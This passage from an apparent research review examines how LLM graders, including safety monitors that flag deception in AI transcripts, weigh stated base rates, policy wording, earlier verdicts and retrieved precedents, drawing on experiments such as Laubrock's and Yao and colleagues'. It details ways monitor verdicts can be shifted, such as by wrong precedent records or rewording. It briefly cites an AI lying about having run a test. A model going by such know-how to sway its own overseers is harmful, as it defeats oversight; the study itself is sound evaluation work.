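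A wrong answer to a probability problem also doesn't show that a model will neglect base rates when grading. A model that makes a multiplication error gets the problem wrong, but it may still become suitably reluctant to flag deception when it reads that deception is rare. A verdict needs no explicit arithmetic, so measuring that reluctance requires testing the verdicts themselves.

Exercises also stipulate that the case is a random draw, which hides the problem of how cases are selected. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) centre a theory on this problem. They propose that language models are good at picking up the statistics of the text they have but fail to account for how that text was selected. They list base-rate neglect as one of five symptoms, and use the term for more than wrong answers to the cab problem. For them, a model neglects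 a base rate when it treats a sample that the question itself has filtered as if it were the whole population.

In a hypothetical case that Scholten and colleagues use as their main example, a model has read twice as much about the governing party as about the opposition, with the same proportions of praise and blame for each. A voter who asks about each party's advantages gets a longer list for the governing party, so the model seems to favour it. If the voter asks about disadvantages instead, that party's list is again longer, and the model seems to oppose it. Neither list is a reason to prefer one party, because the share of praise is the same for both. They regard this symptom as comparatively well documented, but their case relies largely on thought experiments like this one, so it should count as theory for now.

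If the theory holds for graders, asking one to list signs of deception could produce a damning list for almost any long transcript, because long transcripts contain more of everything. Graders would also treat a batch selected by a keyword filter like a random one, even though the filtered batch should contain a far higher proportion of real violations. An experimenter could test this by giving a grader the same transcripts with two accounts of how they were chosen and checking whether its verdicts changed.

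## What a grader does with a base rate it is told

A similar experiment can measure how much a grader relies on a base rate. The experimenter changes only the rate stated in the prompt and records how far the grader's log-odds move.

### The fixed-item test

Write $L(x,\pi)$ for the log-odds that a grader gives to "this item is bad" when it reads item $x$ and a prompt that states the base rate $\pi$. Suppose that

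$$L(x,\pi)=b+e(x)+w\,\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

where $e(x)$ is the evidence the grader finds in the item, $b$ is a constant lean toward one answer, and $w$ is the base-rate weight. Reading the same item under two stated rates cancels the first two terms:

$$w=\frac{L(x,\pi_2)-L(x,\pi_1)}{\ln\frac{\pi_2}{1-\pi_2}-\ln\frac{\pi_1}{1-\pi_1}}.$$

The experimenter doesn't need to know whether the item really is bad or how strong the evidence in it is. Kahneman and Tversky's engineer-lawyer experiment relied on the same cancellation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI, takes a related approach. It infers neglect by comparing participants' decisions about common and rare diseases, so they don't have to do mental arithmetic.

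Suppose a transcript's evidence favours neither side, so the grader gives it a 50% probability when the prompt states a base rate of 50%. If the prompt states 90% instead, the prior odds rise from 1 to 9 and the grader's odds become $9^w$, where $w$ is the weight it gives the stated rate. A weight of 1 is correct and gives odds of 9, or 90%. A weight of 0.5 gives odds of 3, or 75%, and a weight of 1.5 gives odds of 27, or 96%. The same errors in weight have larger consequences for rare behaviour. If the stated rate is 2%, the grader should give the transcript a 2% probability, but a weight of 0.5 gives 12.5% and a weight of 1.5 gives 0.3%.

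The test needs to measure the grader's confidence on a continuous scale. A grader that is 99% sure of its verdict can move a long way on the log-odds scale without changing the verdict, so counting changed verdicts can miss most of the effect of the base rate. With an open model, the experimenter can read the probabilities of the two answer words directly. Otherwise, the experimenter can ask for a probability, which measures what the model writes down, or run the same prompt many times and count the flags, which works badly when nearly all the runs agree.

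### Laubrock's experiment

The most direct test of this kind is Laubrock's study of whether language models can tell AI-written German texts from human ones. It covers six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and the final post-trained version of each. The models are two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3, the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5.

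The models judged three sets of texts. The first contained 300 chat messages, cut to 25 words each. Students had written 61 of them and AI models the rest. The second had 103 segments from a local newspaper and AI imitations of it, and the third had 238 summaries of textbook chapters, half of them written by humans. Each prompt gave a text and asked for a one-word answer, "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI), and the models wrote nothing else. Laubrock took the log probability of "KI" minus that of "Mensch" as the model's log-odds, and averaged it over two versions of the prompt that listed the options in opposite orders.

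The base-rate test added a sentence to the prompt stating that about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI and the rest from humans. The sentence was often false, since the true AI shares were about 80% for the chats, 63% for the newspaper segments and 50% for the summaries. This doesn't affect the measurement, because the test measures what a model does with the number it is given.

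Changing the stated base rate from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of every text by ln 16, or 2.77. The table gives the base-rate weight, which is the average shift divided by 2.77. "AI first" and "human first" refer to which share the sentence named first.

| | Base, AI first | Post-trained, AI first | Base, human first | Post-trained, human first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.84 | 0.06 | 2.03 |
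| Gemma 3 12B | 0.18 | 3.94 | not run | not run |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.15 | 2.26 | not run | not run |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.36 | 1.94 | 0.49 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.51 | 1.32 | not run | not run |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

All six base models neglected the stated rate, and five of the six post-trained models gave it too much weight. If a model finds a text evenly balanced, a stated share of 80% should produce a probability of 80%. The base version of Gemma 3 4B would give about 52%, and the post-trained version above 99%. The exception among the post-trained models was OLMo 3 Think, where the weight given to the stated rate hardly changed with post-training. This version of OLMo 3 was trained to reason at length before answering, which it had no opportunity to do here.

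The base models were also closer to Bayes' rule in that they moved every text by nearly the same amount. The standard deviation of their shifts between texts was 0.08 to 0.33, compared with as much as 3.14 after post-training. The size of the shift varied between sets of texts and option orders too. For the post-trained Gemma 3 12B, it ranged from 6.5 to 14.8, which corresponds to weights between 2.3 and 5.3. The single figure in the table is therefore an average over quite different responses, not a fixed property of the model.

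Laubrock compares the base models to human observers who are conservative in Edwards's sense. He suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the post-trained models treat the sentence less as background information to combine with the text and more as a hint about the expected answer. The uneven shifts fit this idea but don't establish it.

These results look like the opposite of Li and Rui's, whose post-trained models gave the stated rate less than half its proper weight when a description was suggestive. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Li and Rui tested mostly much larger commercial models and had them state a probability in words, whereas Laubrock read the probabilities of the answer words. Li and Rui also used descriptions that strongly suggested a profession, while most of Laubrock's models could barely tell the two kinds of text apart, so the text gave them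 little reason to depart from the stated rate. Researchers would need to apply both methods to the same models to find out which difference matters. Until then, it is too general to conclude that post-trained models over-use base rates.

### Criterion and discrimination

If a model uses the stated rate as a prior, its criterion should move and its discrimination should not.

Laubrock checked this in 72 comparisons, one for each combination of model, training stage, set of texts and option order. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion toward "AI" in 48 of them, and the shift was statistically reliable in 42. In the other 24, the criterion did not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares. The cleanest evidence comes from the 14 comparisons in which the answers varied enough at every stated share for both the criterion and $d'$ to move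 freely. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14, and $d'$ in only 3.

That result supports the theory, but the full set of comparisons fits it less well. Across all 72, $d'$ rose or fell by an average of 0.14, and the 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 28, when chance alone would produce about four. So the stated rate did change how some models ordered the texts, as it must if it moves some texts much further than others. The average change is small next to the average criterion shift of 1.19, but large enough relative to post-training's average effect on discrimination (−0.34) that Laubrock compares training stages only on identical prompts.

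Qwen3 shows why the log-odds are a better measure than the verdicts. Post-training raised its weight from 0.51 to 1.32, which means that its log-odds responded more strongly to the stated base rate. But the post-trained version's criterion moved by only 0.07, compared with 1.73 for the base version, evidently because it gave almost every text the same answer whatever rate the prompt stated. Its log-odds started so far to one side that the response rarely changed the answer. Counting only verdicts would therefore wrongly suggest that post-training had made Qwen3 ignore the base rate.

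### How much of the shift is wording

Prompt changes unrelated to the share of AI texts also moved the criterion. Swapping the order of "human" and "AI" in the question moved it by 0.78 on average. In the base version of OLMo 2, the swap moved it by 3.11, nearly three times as much as raising the stated share from 20% to 80% did. That model called 89% of the chat messages AI with one order and none of them with the other.

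Adding a sentence stating that the share was 50% moved the criterion by 0.42 compared with a prompt without that sentence. This control is harder to interpret than the swap. If the model's original criterion reflected a share other than 50%, part of the shift could be a sensible correction. The rest would be a response to the extra words.

Neither effect directly affects the weights in the table, because those average over both option orders and compare two prompts that both contain the base-rate sentence. But an experimenter who uses one option order and compares verdicts with and without the sentence could easily mistake a response to wording for use of the rate.

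The weights also depend on wording, as the "human first" columns show. "20% AI and 80% human" conveys the same information as "80% human and 20% AI", so a Bayesian reader would respond identically to both. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B had a weight of 3.84 with AI first and 2.03 with human first, so nearly half of its shift depended on the order. OLMo 2's weight also fell, from 1.94 to 1.58. Both models stayed above 1 in either order, and the three base models tested both ways stayed below 1, so the order changed the size of the errors but not their direction.

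A model's preference for a particular answer word is another possible confound. In their study of tool use, Dong and colleagues measured this preference by asking models whether using a tool was wise in some situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room, and then whether it was a mistake. "No" means "don't act" in the first version and "act" in the second. If $\tau$ is a model's real threshold for acting and $b$ is its preference for the word "No", its apparent threshold is $\tau+b$ with the first question and $\tau-b$ with the second. Averaging the two gives $\tau$, and half the difference gives $b$.

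In 4 of the 16 models that answered both versions, $b$ was between 3 and 4 on an evidence scale that runs only from −3 to 3, while the real threshold was within one unit of zero. These models had looked very reluctant to act, but most of that was a preference for "No". A grader that answers "yes" or "no" to "Does this transcript contain deception?" could have the same problem. The fixed-item test removes a constant preference, because the preference is the same under both stated rates. It can't remove a preference that the base-rate sentence itself creates, for example if "80%" next to "AI" makes "AI" a more likely next word, so the reversed sentence is a useful check.

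### Over-use or overconfidence

A weight above 1 can arise in two ways. A model may give the stated rate too much influence compared with the text, or it may exaggerate everything, including the text. The learner model in *Two base rates, two weights* separates these by multiplying the whole sum of evidence and weighted prior by a common factor $\gamma$. Adapted to a grader, and leaving out any constant lean, it becomes

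$$L(x,\pi)=\gamma\left[e(x)+\rho\,\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right].$$

The fixed-item test measures the product $\gamma\rho$, so a grader with $\gamma=2$ and $\rho=1$ has the same measured weight, 2, as one with $\gamma=1$ and $\rho=2$.

The two graders will reach different verdicts. Suppose the prompt states that 20% of texts are AI-written, and an AI is 8 times as likely as a human to produce the text being graded. The prior odds of AI are 1 to 4, so Bayes' rule gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of AI. The first grader squares these odds to 4 to 1. It is overconfident, at 80% instead of 67%, but it will always give the right verdict because multiplying the log-odds by a positive number can't change their sign. The second grader squares only the prior odds, to 1 to 16, which gives final odds of 1 to 2, so it answers "human".

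Laubrock's models did become more extreme in general after post-training. Among texts with the same true author type, the standard deviation of the log-odds was 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the post-trained ones. Dividing each model's base-rate shift by this standard deviation roughly compares the effect of the rate with that of the text. This ratio was 0.9 to 3.3 in the base models and 2.0 to 5.3 after post-training. It grew in five of the six families and shrank in OLMo 3 Think.

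With the human share named first, the relative shift grew only in Gemma 3 4B, from 0.8 to 4.2 standard deviations. OLMo 2's went from 2.5 to 2.4, so in that wording the larger weight it gives the rate seems to reflect more extreme probabilities overall. The spread is also an imperfect measure, because it shows how differently a model treats the texts, not how differently it should treat them. It is fairly secure that the probabilities of these post-trained models respond too strongly to a stated rate. That the rate gains influence at the expense of the text is well supported for Gemma 3 4B and uncertain for the others.

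Both faults distort the grader's output if a developer uses it as a probability. If the developer uses it only as a flag at the 50% mark, general overconfidence does no harm, and a developer who tried to correct the measured weight by telling the grader to rely less on the base rate would make its verdicts worse.

### When a weight of 1 is not the target

Laubrock treats the Bayesian shift as a reference point, not as a norm that every sensible judge must meet. The calculation assumes that the stated share is the true prior and that nothing else changes. If the mix of cases drifts over time, a judge may be right to discount a stated share that could be out of date. The calculation also treats the log-odds of two answer words as the model's posterior, which is questionable for base models that put only about half of their probability on those words.

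Doubt about the stated share has the same effect as drift. Suppose a grader gives the stated share an even chance of being true and otherwise assumes that half the texts are AI-written. A stated share of 80% then implies a prior of 65%, and a stated 20% implies 35%. The log-odds of the prior rise by 1.24 between the two, which would look like a weight of 0.45. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 had weights close to that. Nothing suggests that they reasoned this way, but a weight of this size does not by itself prove a mistake.

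This kind of doubt can't explain weights of 2 or 4, because it only pulls the prior toward some other fixed value. It is also an implausible explanation for a weight of 0.06, which would require near-total disbelief in an ordinary statement about a study.

### From authorship to safety grading

The experiment has one author and covers one kind of judgment by fairly small open models. Laubrock also tested the same models on whether statements from public sets were true. Other researchers can rerun that test, but Laubrock reports the base-rate weights only for the authorship texts, which are confidential or under copyright. The newspaper segments come from only 14 articles. Laubrock gives weights only for the first and last versions of each model, so we can't tell which stage of post-training raised the weights.

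One difference from safety grading seems especially important, which is that a safety grader usually writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Li and Rui found that prompting a model to calculate could make it use a base rate it had neglected, so a model's one-word answer may be a poor guide to what it does after a page of analysis.

Second, the evidence in a transcript can be strong. When a model plainly lies about having run a test, the prior should matter much less than it does when the grader sees only a 25-word chat message. The hardest cases for a safety grader combine strong-looking evidence with a very low base rate. An experiment whose texts carry almost no usable signal can't show how the grader handles that conflict.

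Third, the behaviour may be far rarer than 20%. At a stated rate of 2% and a flagging threshold of 50%, a grader following Bayes' rule would flag a transcript once the evidence favoured deception by more than 49 to 1. If the post-trained Gemma 3 4B kept its weight of 3.84 on the base rate and took the evidence at face value, it would need evidence of about 3 million to 1, so telling it the true rate would in practice stop it from flagging anything. With the base model's weight of 0.06, evidence of 1.3 to 1 would be enough, and it would flag almost anything that looked slightly suspicious. These figures extrapolate well beyond the 20% to 80% range in which the weights were measured, so they illustrate how much the weight matters rather than predict how either model would behave.

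A limited search found no study that gives a grader different stated prevalences for the same items in content moderation, medical triage or safety grading. Some related studies vary the actual mix of items instead. In moderation, *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) varied the share of harmful sentences in a long prompt from 5% to 50%, and found that models became more inclined to label sentences harmful as the share rose. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) report 12 studies in which Google's gemini-1.5-flash judged whether people were lying, and they varied the proportion of lies, among other things. Changing the actual mix changes the material as well as the rate, so these studies can't show how a model uses a rate stated in its instructions.

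Medical papers have approached the question through the prompt. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to start from how common a condition is in the general population and update on the patient's details. The prompt gives no figure, so the model has to supply one, and the base-rate weight cannot be calculated without a stated change in the prior to compare with the change in the model's response. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) recommends that people who label clinical data with language models match their prompts to the prevalence of the condition, but its evidence is a simulation with preset error rates, in which no language model read a prompt. *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, on radiological diagnosis, is the closest in subject, but diagnostic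 performance is a different outcome from base-rate weight. A model's accuracy can improve when it learns that a disease is common, even if it gives that information several times too much influence or only a fraction of what it deserves.

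## Rates a grader assumes or picks up from earlier cases

Most grading prompts state no base rate, so the grader's expectations come from its training and from any other cases in the prompt, such as earlier verdicts in the same conversation or past cases retrieved from a database.

In the equation for the fixed-item test, an expectation from training would be part of the constant $b$. If a grader assumes, without being told a rate, that 30% of transcripts are bad, $b$ includes the log-odds of 30%, or −0.85. But $b$ also includes any preference for one answer word and any general caution, and verdicts alone don't separate the three. Experiments on trained expectations therefore measure how much a grader's verdicts change when the prompt supplies new information or new rules, rather than the rate the grader assumes.

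### What training teaches a grader to expect

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 graders: ten general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three models fine-tuned for safety classification. In the main experiments, the graders labelled user requests as safe or unsafe under a written policy. One set had 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Another had 194 English requests, each mentioning an event or slang term from after July 2024, around when many of the models' training data ended. A third, public set had 1,000 model responses to unsafe requests.

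The study divides grading into two steps. The grader works out what a request is about and how severe it is, then applies the policy to that reading. Training supplies expectations at both steps, first about what the words mean and then about whether such content counts as unsafe. To test the first, the researchers added an explanation $c_i$ to the request $x_i$. To test the second, they replaced the policy $s$ with another policy $s'$. They called the two resulting flip rates sensitivity (here in a different sense from the share of true positives flagged) and steerability:

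$$\text{Sens}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{f(x_i\oplus c_i\mid s)\neq f(x_i\mid s)\},\qquad \text{Steer}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{f(x_i\mid s')\neq f(x_i\mid s)\}$$

Here $f$ is the grader's verdict, $\oplus$ joins the explanation to the request in the prompt, and $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when the verdict changes and 0 otherwise. A flip rate counts changes both for the better and for the worse, so the researchers also tracked accuracy and the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

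Explaining the new terms raised F1 by 0.06 on average, an improvement of about 10%. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. Explanations did not consistently help on the multilingual set, probably because most of the graders already knew the regional terms. Verdicts changed about twice as often on the English set, and within each set they changed more often when a request contained words rare in web text. Explanations taken from other requests did not noticeably lower F1.

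This is roughly what Bayes' rule would predict, since new evidence should matter most where the prior is weak. Alloula and colleagues interpret it that way, but they did not measure any grader's prior. Word frequency is a rough stand-in for the prior, because a common word can acquire a new meaning that the grader doesn't know.

The graders responded much less to changes in the policy. They were about as accurate with no policy in the prompt as with the standard one, so good agreement with human labels doesn't show that a grader has used the policy. The researchers then tested two altered definitions of "unsafe". One treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other treated any mention of a listed topic as unsafe, including a neutral question about where to find help with self-harm. On the multilingual set, the graders changed an average of 5%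 of their verdicts when the new definitions required them to change more than 15%.

Two further tests suggest that the graders could understand the definitions. When the policy said that only ball sports were unsafe, most graders labelled sports texts without error. But the Claude models and the small model Tiny Aya still got 15% to 45% wrong on material that is ordinarily unsafe but unrelated to ball sports. When the researchers kept the altered safety definitions but called the two classes "1" and "2", the graders changed more than twice as many verdicts. The graders apparently learned a meaning of "unsafe" in training that interferes with the definition in the prompt.

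These results are about what a grader counts as unsafe, not how common it expects unsafe requests to be. The two are easy to confuse because both are called priors, and they also interact. If a developer tells a grader that 2% of requests are unsafe, that figure depends on the developer's definition of unsafe. If the grader applies its own definition instead, the 2% rate doesn't match what it is judging, and even a base-rate weight of exactly 1 won't make its verdicts right.

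### Strict and lenient policies

Graders were far more responsive in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026). The study gave five models records of what AI agents had done, together with a strict and a lenient version of a safety policy. Both versions covered the same risks but set different thresholds, such as "any violation" and "clear and significant violations". Each model judged 200 records under both. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 32% of its verdicts, Gemini 3 Flash 35%, GPT-5.4-mini 61.5% and DeepSeek-V3.2 70.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, changed 59%. Of the 516 changes, 515 went from unsafe under the strict policy to safe under the lenient one, as expected.

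The two studies are compatible. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one only requires moving the criterion, because the grader keeps the same idea of harm and needs more of it before flagging. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts act mostly on the criterion, so graders can plausibly do this. But moving a single threshold can't satisfy a policy that makes self-harm safe and sexual content unsafe, because the grader has to become more lenient about one topic and stricter about the other. The version that made every mention of a topic unsafe is harder to explain, since it is simply a very strict standard. One possible reason is that it requires the grader to flag harmless requests for help, which safety training may have taught it to allow.

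Flip rates also depend on which items are tested. The benchmark that supplied the records has two human labels for each, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. The labels disagree for about 10% of the full set, but Weng and colleagues deliberately drew a sample in which the labels disagree for half. If the 200 records had that even split, human judges would also have changed about half of their verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash would then have changed too few, and DeepSeek-V3.2 too many. Similarly, the 5% in the other study is low mainly because over 15% of verdicts should have changed. Flip rates from different test sets can't be compared without knowing how many verdicts should have changed in each.

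A consistent direction also does not show that the right verdicts changed. A grader that called everything unsafe under the strict policy and everything safe under the lenient one would have a flip rate of 100% and a perfect direction score. The two studies also used different kinds of material and had no grader in common. A better test would apply both kinds of policy change to the same items with the same graders, and count the required verdict changes separately from the others.

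The reconciliation is mildly encouraging for base rates, because using a stated rate correctly requires only a change of threshold, which is the kind of change graders seem able to make. But Laubrock's base-rate weights, which range from 0.06 to 3.94, suggest that graders often won't move the threshold by the right amount.

Rewording a policy without changing its meaning also affects verdicts. In the same study, three annotators checked that the rewritten policies kept the same meaning, and the researchers subtracted the rate at which repeated identical prompts disagreed. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy still changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts. Weng and colleagues say the graders react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. This overstates the similarity, since the strict-to-lenient switch changed 70.5% of the same model's verdicts. But even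 a small wording effect matters when the behaviour is rare. If 2% of transcripts are bad, a rewrite that changes 9% of verdicts changes more than four times as many verdicts as there are bad transcripts.

### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

Developers sometimes save money by grading many items in one conversation, which leaves all the earlier verdicts in the prompt. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested how those verdicts affect the next one. Twelve models judged 21 test items for each of three yes-or-no questions: whether some code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was a healthy choice. Each model judged every item ten times with no history and ten times after each of several prepared histories. A history had 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with correct answers, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes", or evenly split. The experiment collected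 84,088 responses.

Temkit reports an average shift of about five percentage points, which it describes as a pull toward the prevailing answer in the history. The standardised effect was 0.36 standard deviations on items where a model's own answers had varied and 0.15 on items it had always answered the same way. The average shift was no larger after 50 turns than after 5. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the model's most common answer differed from its answer without a history.

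However, the direction of the shift is doubtful. The bias score is the change in the probability of a target answer, which is "no" after a history that is mostly "no" or evenly split, and "yes" after one that is mostly "yes". The three results look different when put on the same scale.

| Earlier answers | Reported score | Answer it counts | Implied change in "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.113 | "no" | +11 points |
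| Half and half | −0.101 | "no" | +10 points |
| 90% "yes" | +0.053 | "yes" | +5 points |

By the stated formula, every history made "yes" more likely, and a mostly-"no" history did so the most. Two other results in the paper are consistent with this reading. On the code questions, Temkit measured the probability that the first answer word was "yes". It started at 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B, and rose after both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories. The paper also lists five forum comments that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected all ten times when shown them alone and accepted all ten times after a mostly-"no" history. The five-point average combines changes in "no" with changes in "yes", and on one scale it is about nine points toward "yes".

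On this reading, the experiment doesn't show that graders over-use the rate of earlier answers. Results with mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories differed by only about six points, in the opposite direction from what copying the majority would produce. Most of the shift came from having any earlier judgments in the prompt. When Temkit replaced fifty evenly split judgments with factual questions, such as the capital of France, the shift on code items fell from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B.

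The same comparison weakens another of the paper's conclusions, that five biased turns are enough to cause the shift wherever they appear. Temkit placed five biased turns at the start, at the end or throughout a 50-turn conversation whose other turns were evenly split, and the shift was 36 to 39 points in all three arrangements. But evenly split histories of the same length had already shifted these two models by 30 and 45 points, an average of 37.5, so the five biased turns may have added nothing.

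If earlier items are a random sample from the same population, a grader with no other information should learn the base rate from them. If it starts with every rate of "yes" equally likely, its estimate should be 2/12 (17%) after nine "no" answers and one "yes", and 6/52 (12%) after 45 and 5. In log-odds, the estimate moves from 0 to −1.61 and then to −2.04, so most of the learning happens in the first ten items. The absence of growth with a longer history is therefore weaker evidence against Bayesian learning than Temkit takes it to be. The direction of the effect is better evidence, since a Bayesian learner would say "yes" less often after a mostly-"no" history. If the earlier items were chosen for other reasons, as in this experiment, they carry no information about the rate, so the grader should ignore them.

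The size of the effect is also uncertain, because about 7% of the responses could not be read as "yes" or "no". Under the least favourable assumption about those responses, the overall effect would shrink from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.025.

Temkit mainly advises grading each item in a fresh context. This works whichever way earlier items would shift the verdict, because the grader doesn't see them. Fresh contexts cost more because the provider can reuse less of its prompt processing. If that is too expensive, he suggests saving them for uncertain items and mixing items with expected "yes" and "no" answers in each batch.

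Mixing is hard to apply when the behaviour is rare. At a base rate of 2%, a random batch of ten transcripts has no bad ones 82% of the time, and building a balanced batch requires already knowing which transcripts are bad. A batched safety grader would therefore usually see an almost unbroken run of one answer. It is unclear whether this would make it flag more or less, because "yes" meant approval in Temkit's questions but means a flag in a question such as "Does this transcript contain deception?"

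### Decisions recorded in retrieved cases

Retrieved examples give clearer evidence of over-use. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that approve or deny refund and claim requests under a written policy. The model saw the policy, a request and three similar past cases with their facts and recorded decisions. The main experiment used 65 requests under paraphrases of nine real policies. All were close calls that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had both approved and denied at least once in four tries.

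One customer asked for a refund on a computer game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours. The policy guarantees refunds only under two hours of play and leaves other requests to discretion. DeepSeek approved the request once in six tries without past cases, and never when given three similar cases marked as denied. When the researchers changed only those three marks to "approve", DeepSeek approved it all six times.

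The researchers varied the facts and the recorded decisions separately. For each request, they wrote six near-copies, changing details so that the policy supported approving three and denying the other three. The table gives DeepSeek's approval rates for the original requests. Without past cases, the rate was 55.1%.

| Decisions on record | Past cases that merit approval | Past cases that merit denial |
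|---|---|---|
| All approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| All denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised the approval rate by an average of 41.7 points. The effect was 32.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna on the same policies, and between 31 and 54 points for three models on invented policies. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect on the invented policies from 55 points to 38, but also made the model stricter in general.

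The facts of the earlier cases had the opposite effect. When the cases were shown without their decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26 percentage points less often alongside strong cases than alongside weak ones. The strong cases may have helped the model notice what the request lacked, or they may have raised its standard for approval. The researchers could not tell which. But the drop was about as large for requests that human annotators would approve as for those they would deny, so it was not just a correction toward the right answer.

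In an accurate database, strong cases are approved and weak ones denied, so the effects of the facts and the decisions partly cancel. The approval rate was 44.1% with three strong cases marked as approved and 28.7% with three weak ones marked as denied. This 15-point difference underestimates how strongly the recorded decisions affect the model.

A large effect does not necessarily mean the model over-used the past cases. Suppose the three past cases were a random sample of cases just like the request, and the model started with no idea how often such cases are approved. Three approvals out of three would put the chance of approval at 4/5, and none out of three would put it at 1/5, a difference of 2.77 in log-odds. The averages in the table imply differences of about 2.6 for strong cases and 1.9 for weak ones, so by this measure the model did not overreact. But the model was supposed to follow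 the policy, not past practice, and in two of the six conditions with past cases, the past decisions contradicted the policy.

Less relevant cases provide a better test. When DeepSeek saw near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell from 43 points to 9 (interval 0 to 16.5), so it evidently did not treat all recorded decisions alike. On the invented policies, however, clear-cut cases that were not near-copies of the request still moved its approval rate by 15 to 23 points, depending on where in the conversation they appeared. Those decisions provide little evidence about a borderline request, so a shift of that size is hard to justify.

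The effect of wrong records is stronger evidence. The researchers built a database of 468 past cases under the invented policies, and a keyword search retrieved three for each request. When they flipped a quarter of the recorded decisions at random, DeepSeek's decisions moved by 18.3 points in the direction of the flips, with an interval from 8.1 to 32.4. When they instead flipped the quarter of cases that the search ranked highest, the decisions moved by 40.2 points. DeepSeek could have detected many of these errors, because more than half of the database consisted of near-copies that it had decided correctly in both of two tries. When it was told to work out each past decision again, random flips still moved its decisions by 10.8 points.

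The researchers added the analysis that produced the 18-point figure after setting their plan, and the planned measure gave 15.7. Belief in wrong records doesn't account for all 18 points, since the model scored 7.8 on the same measure with no past cases in the prompt. This is probably because correct records also pull decisions toward themselves, and removing that pull counts in the same direction as a flip.

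As a remedy, Yao and colleagues had a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts, and showed the new decision instead of the stored one. Four versions of this check reduced the movement caused by random flips to between −2 and 6 points. But the checking models also made errors, and on the planned measure, which includes those errors, the estimated reduction was 31% to 50%, short of the 70% goal. Showing only the facts, without the recorded decisions, worked about as well against random flips (2.9 points), but less well when the flips were concentrated on the cases most likely to be retrieved (16.7 points).

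These were customer requests, and the models were acting on them rather than grading another system, but many grading prompts have the same structure. A developer might give a grader three past transcripts with their verdicts, chosen because they resemble the current one or illustrate the rubric. Three examples can only imply a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and the real rate may not be close to any of these. If the system also stores the grader's new verdicts and retrieves them later, one false flag could make the grader more likely to flag the next similar transcript.

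### Prevalence-induced concept change

In a related effect, people broaden a category as examples of it become rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged in colour from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, and these people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same happened when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer. Warning people about the effect, or paying them to resist it, did not remove it.

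Levari's participants made a worse error than base-rate neglect. As a behaviour becomes rarer, Bayes' rule calls for a stricter criterion. Someone who neglects the base rate keeps the same criterion, but these participants adopted a looser one. In the terms of the fixed-item test, their base-rate weight was negative, although that test uses a stated rate and the participants learned theirs from experience.

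Some of the language-model results also suggest that a model judges an item partly by comparison with earlier ones. Weak past cases made DeepSeek more favourable to a borderline request than strong ones did. Chen and colleagues (2024), whom both Yao and colleagues and Temkit cite, found that models gave documents lower relevance scores after judging highly relevant ones. On the recalculated scale, Temkit's models also said "yes" more often after mostly-"no" histories than after mostly-"yes" ones.

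The resemblance is only partial, because none of these experiments made a category gradually rarer over a long sequence. The closest one had DeepSeek decide three clear-cut requests before a borderline one in the same conversation. It approved the borderline request 9.4 percentage points less often after three strong requests than after three weak ones, but the interval for the difference ran from −26.8 to 5.4, so there may be no effect. A fuller test would give a grader several hundred transcripts in one conversation, gradually reduce the share of bad ones from half to a few per cent, and insert the same borderline transcripts early and late. A second group of graders would see those borderline transcripts in fresh contexts.

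A grader that sees every transcript in a fresh context can't drift in this way, but the people who check its work can. If reviewers label transcripts over several months while the bad behaviour becomes rarer, they may start to call milder cases bad, and a grader with a fixed standard would then appear to miss more bad cases.

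## How graders treat statistical evidence and answers that rely on it

A grader can get base rates from its training, its instructions or earlier cases, but also from the material it grades. An answer may argue from how common something is, and the grader must decide whether that argument deserves credit. Experiments on people suggest that this is a separate skill from getting the probability right, because people who accept a statistic often refuse to act on it, or think badly of someone who does.

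### The Wells effect

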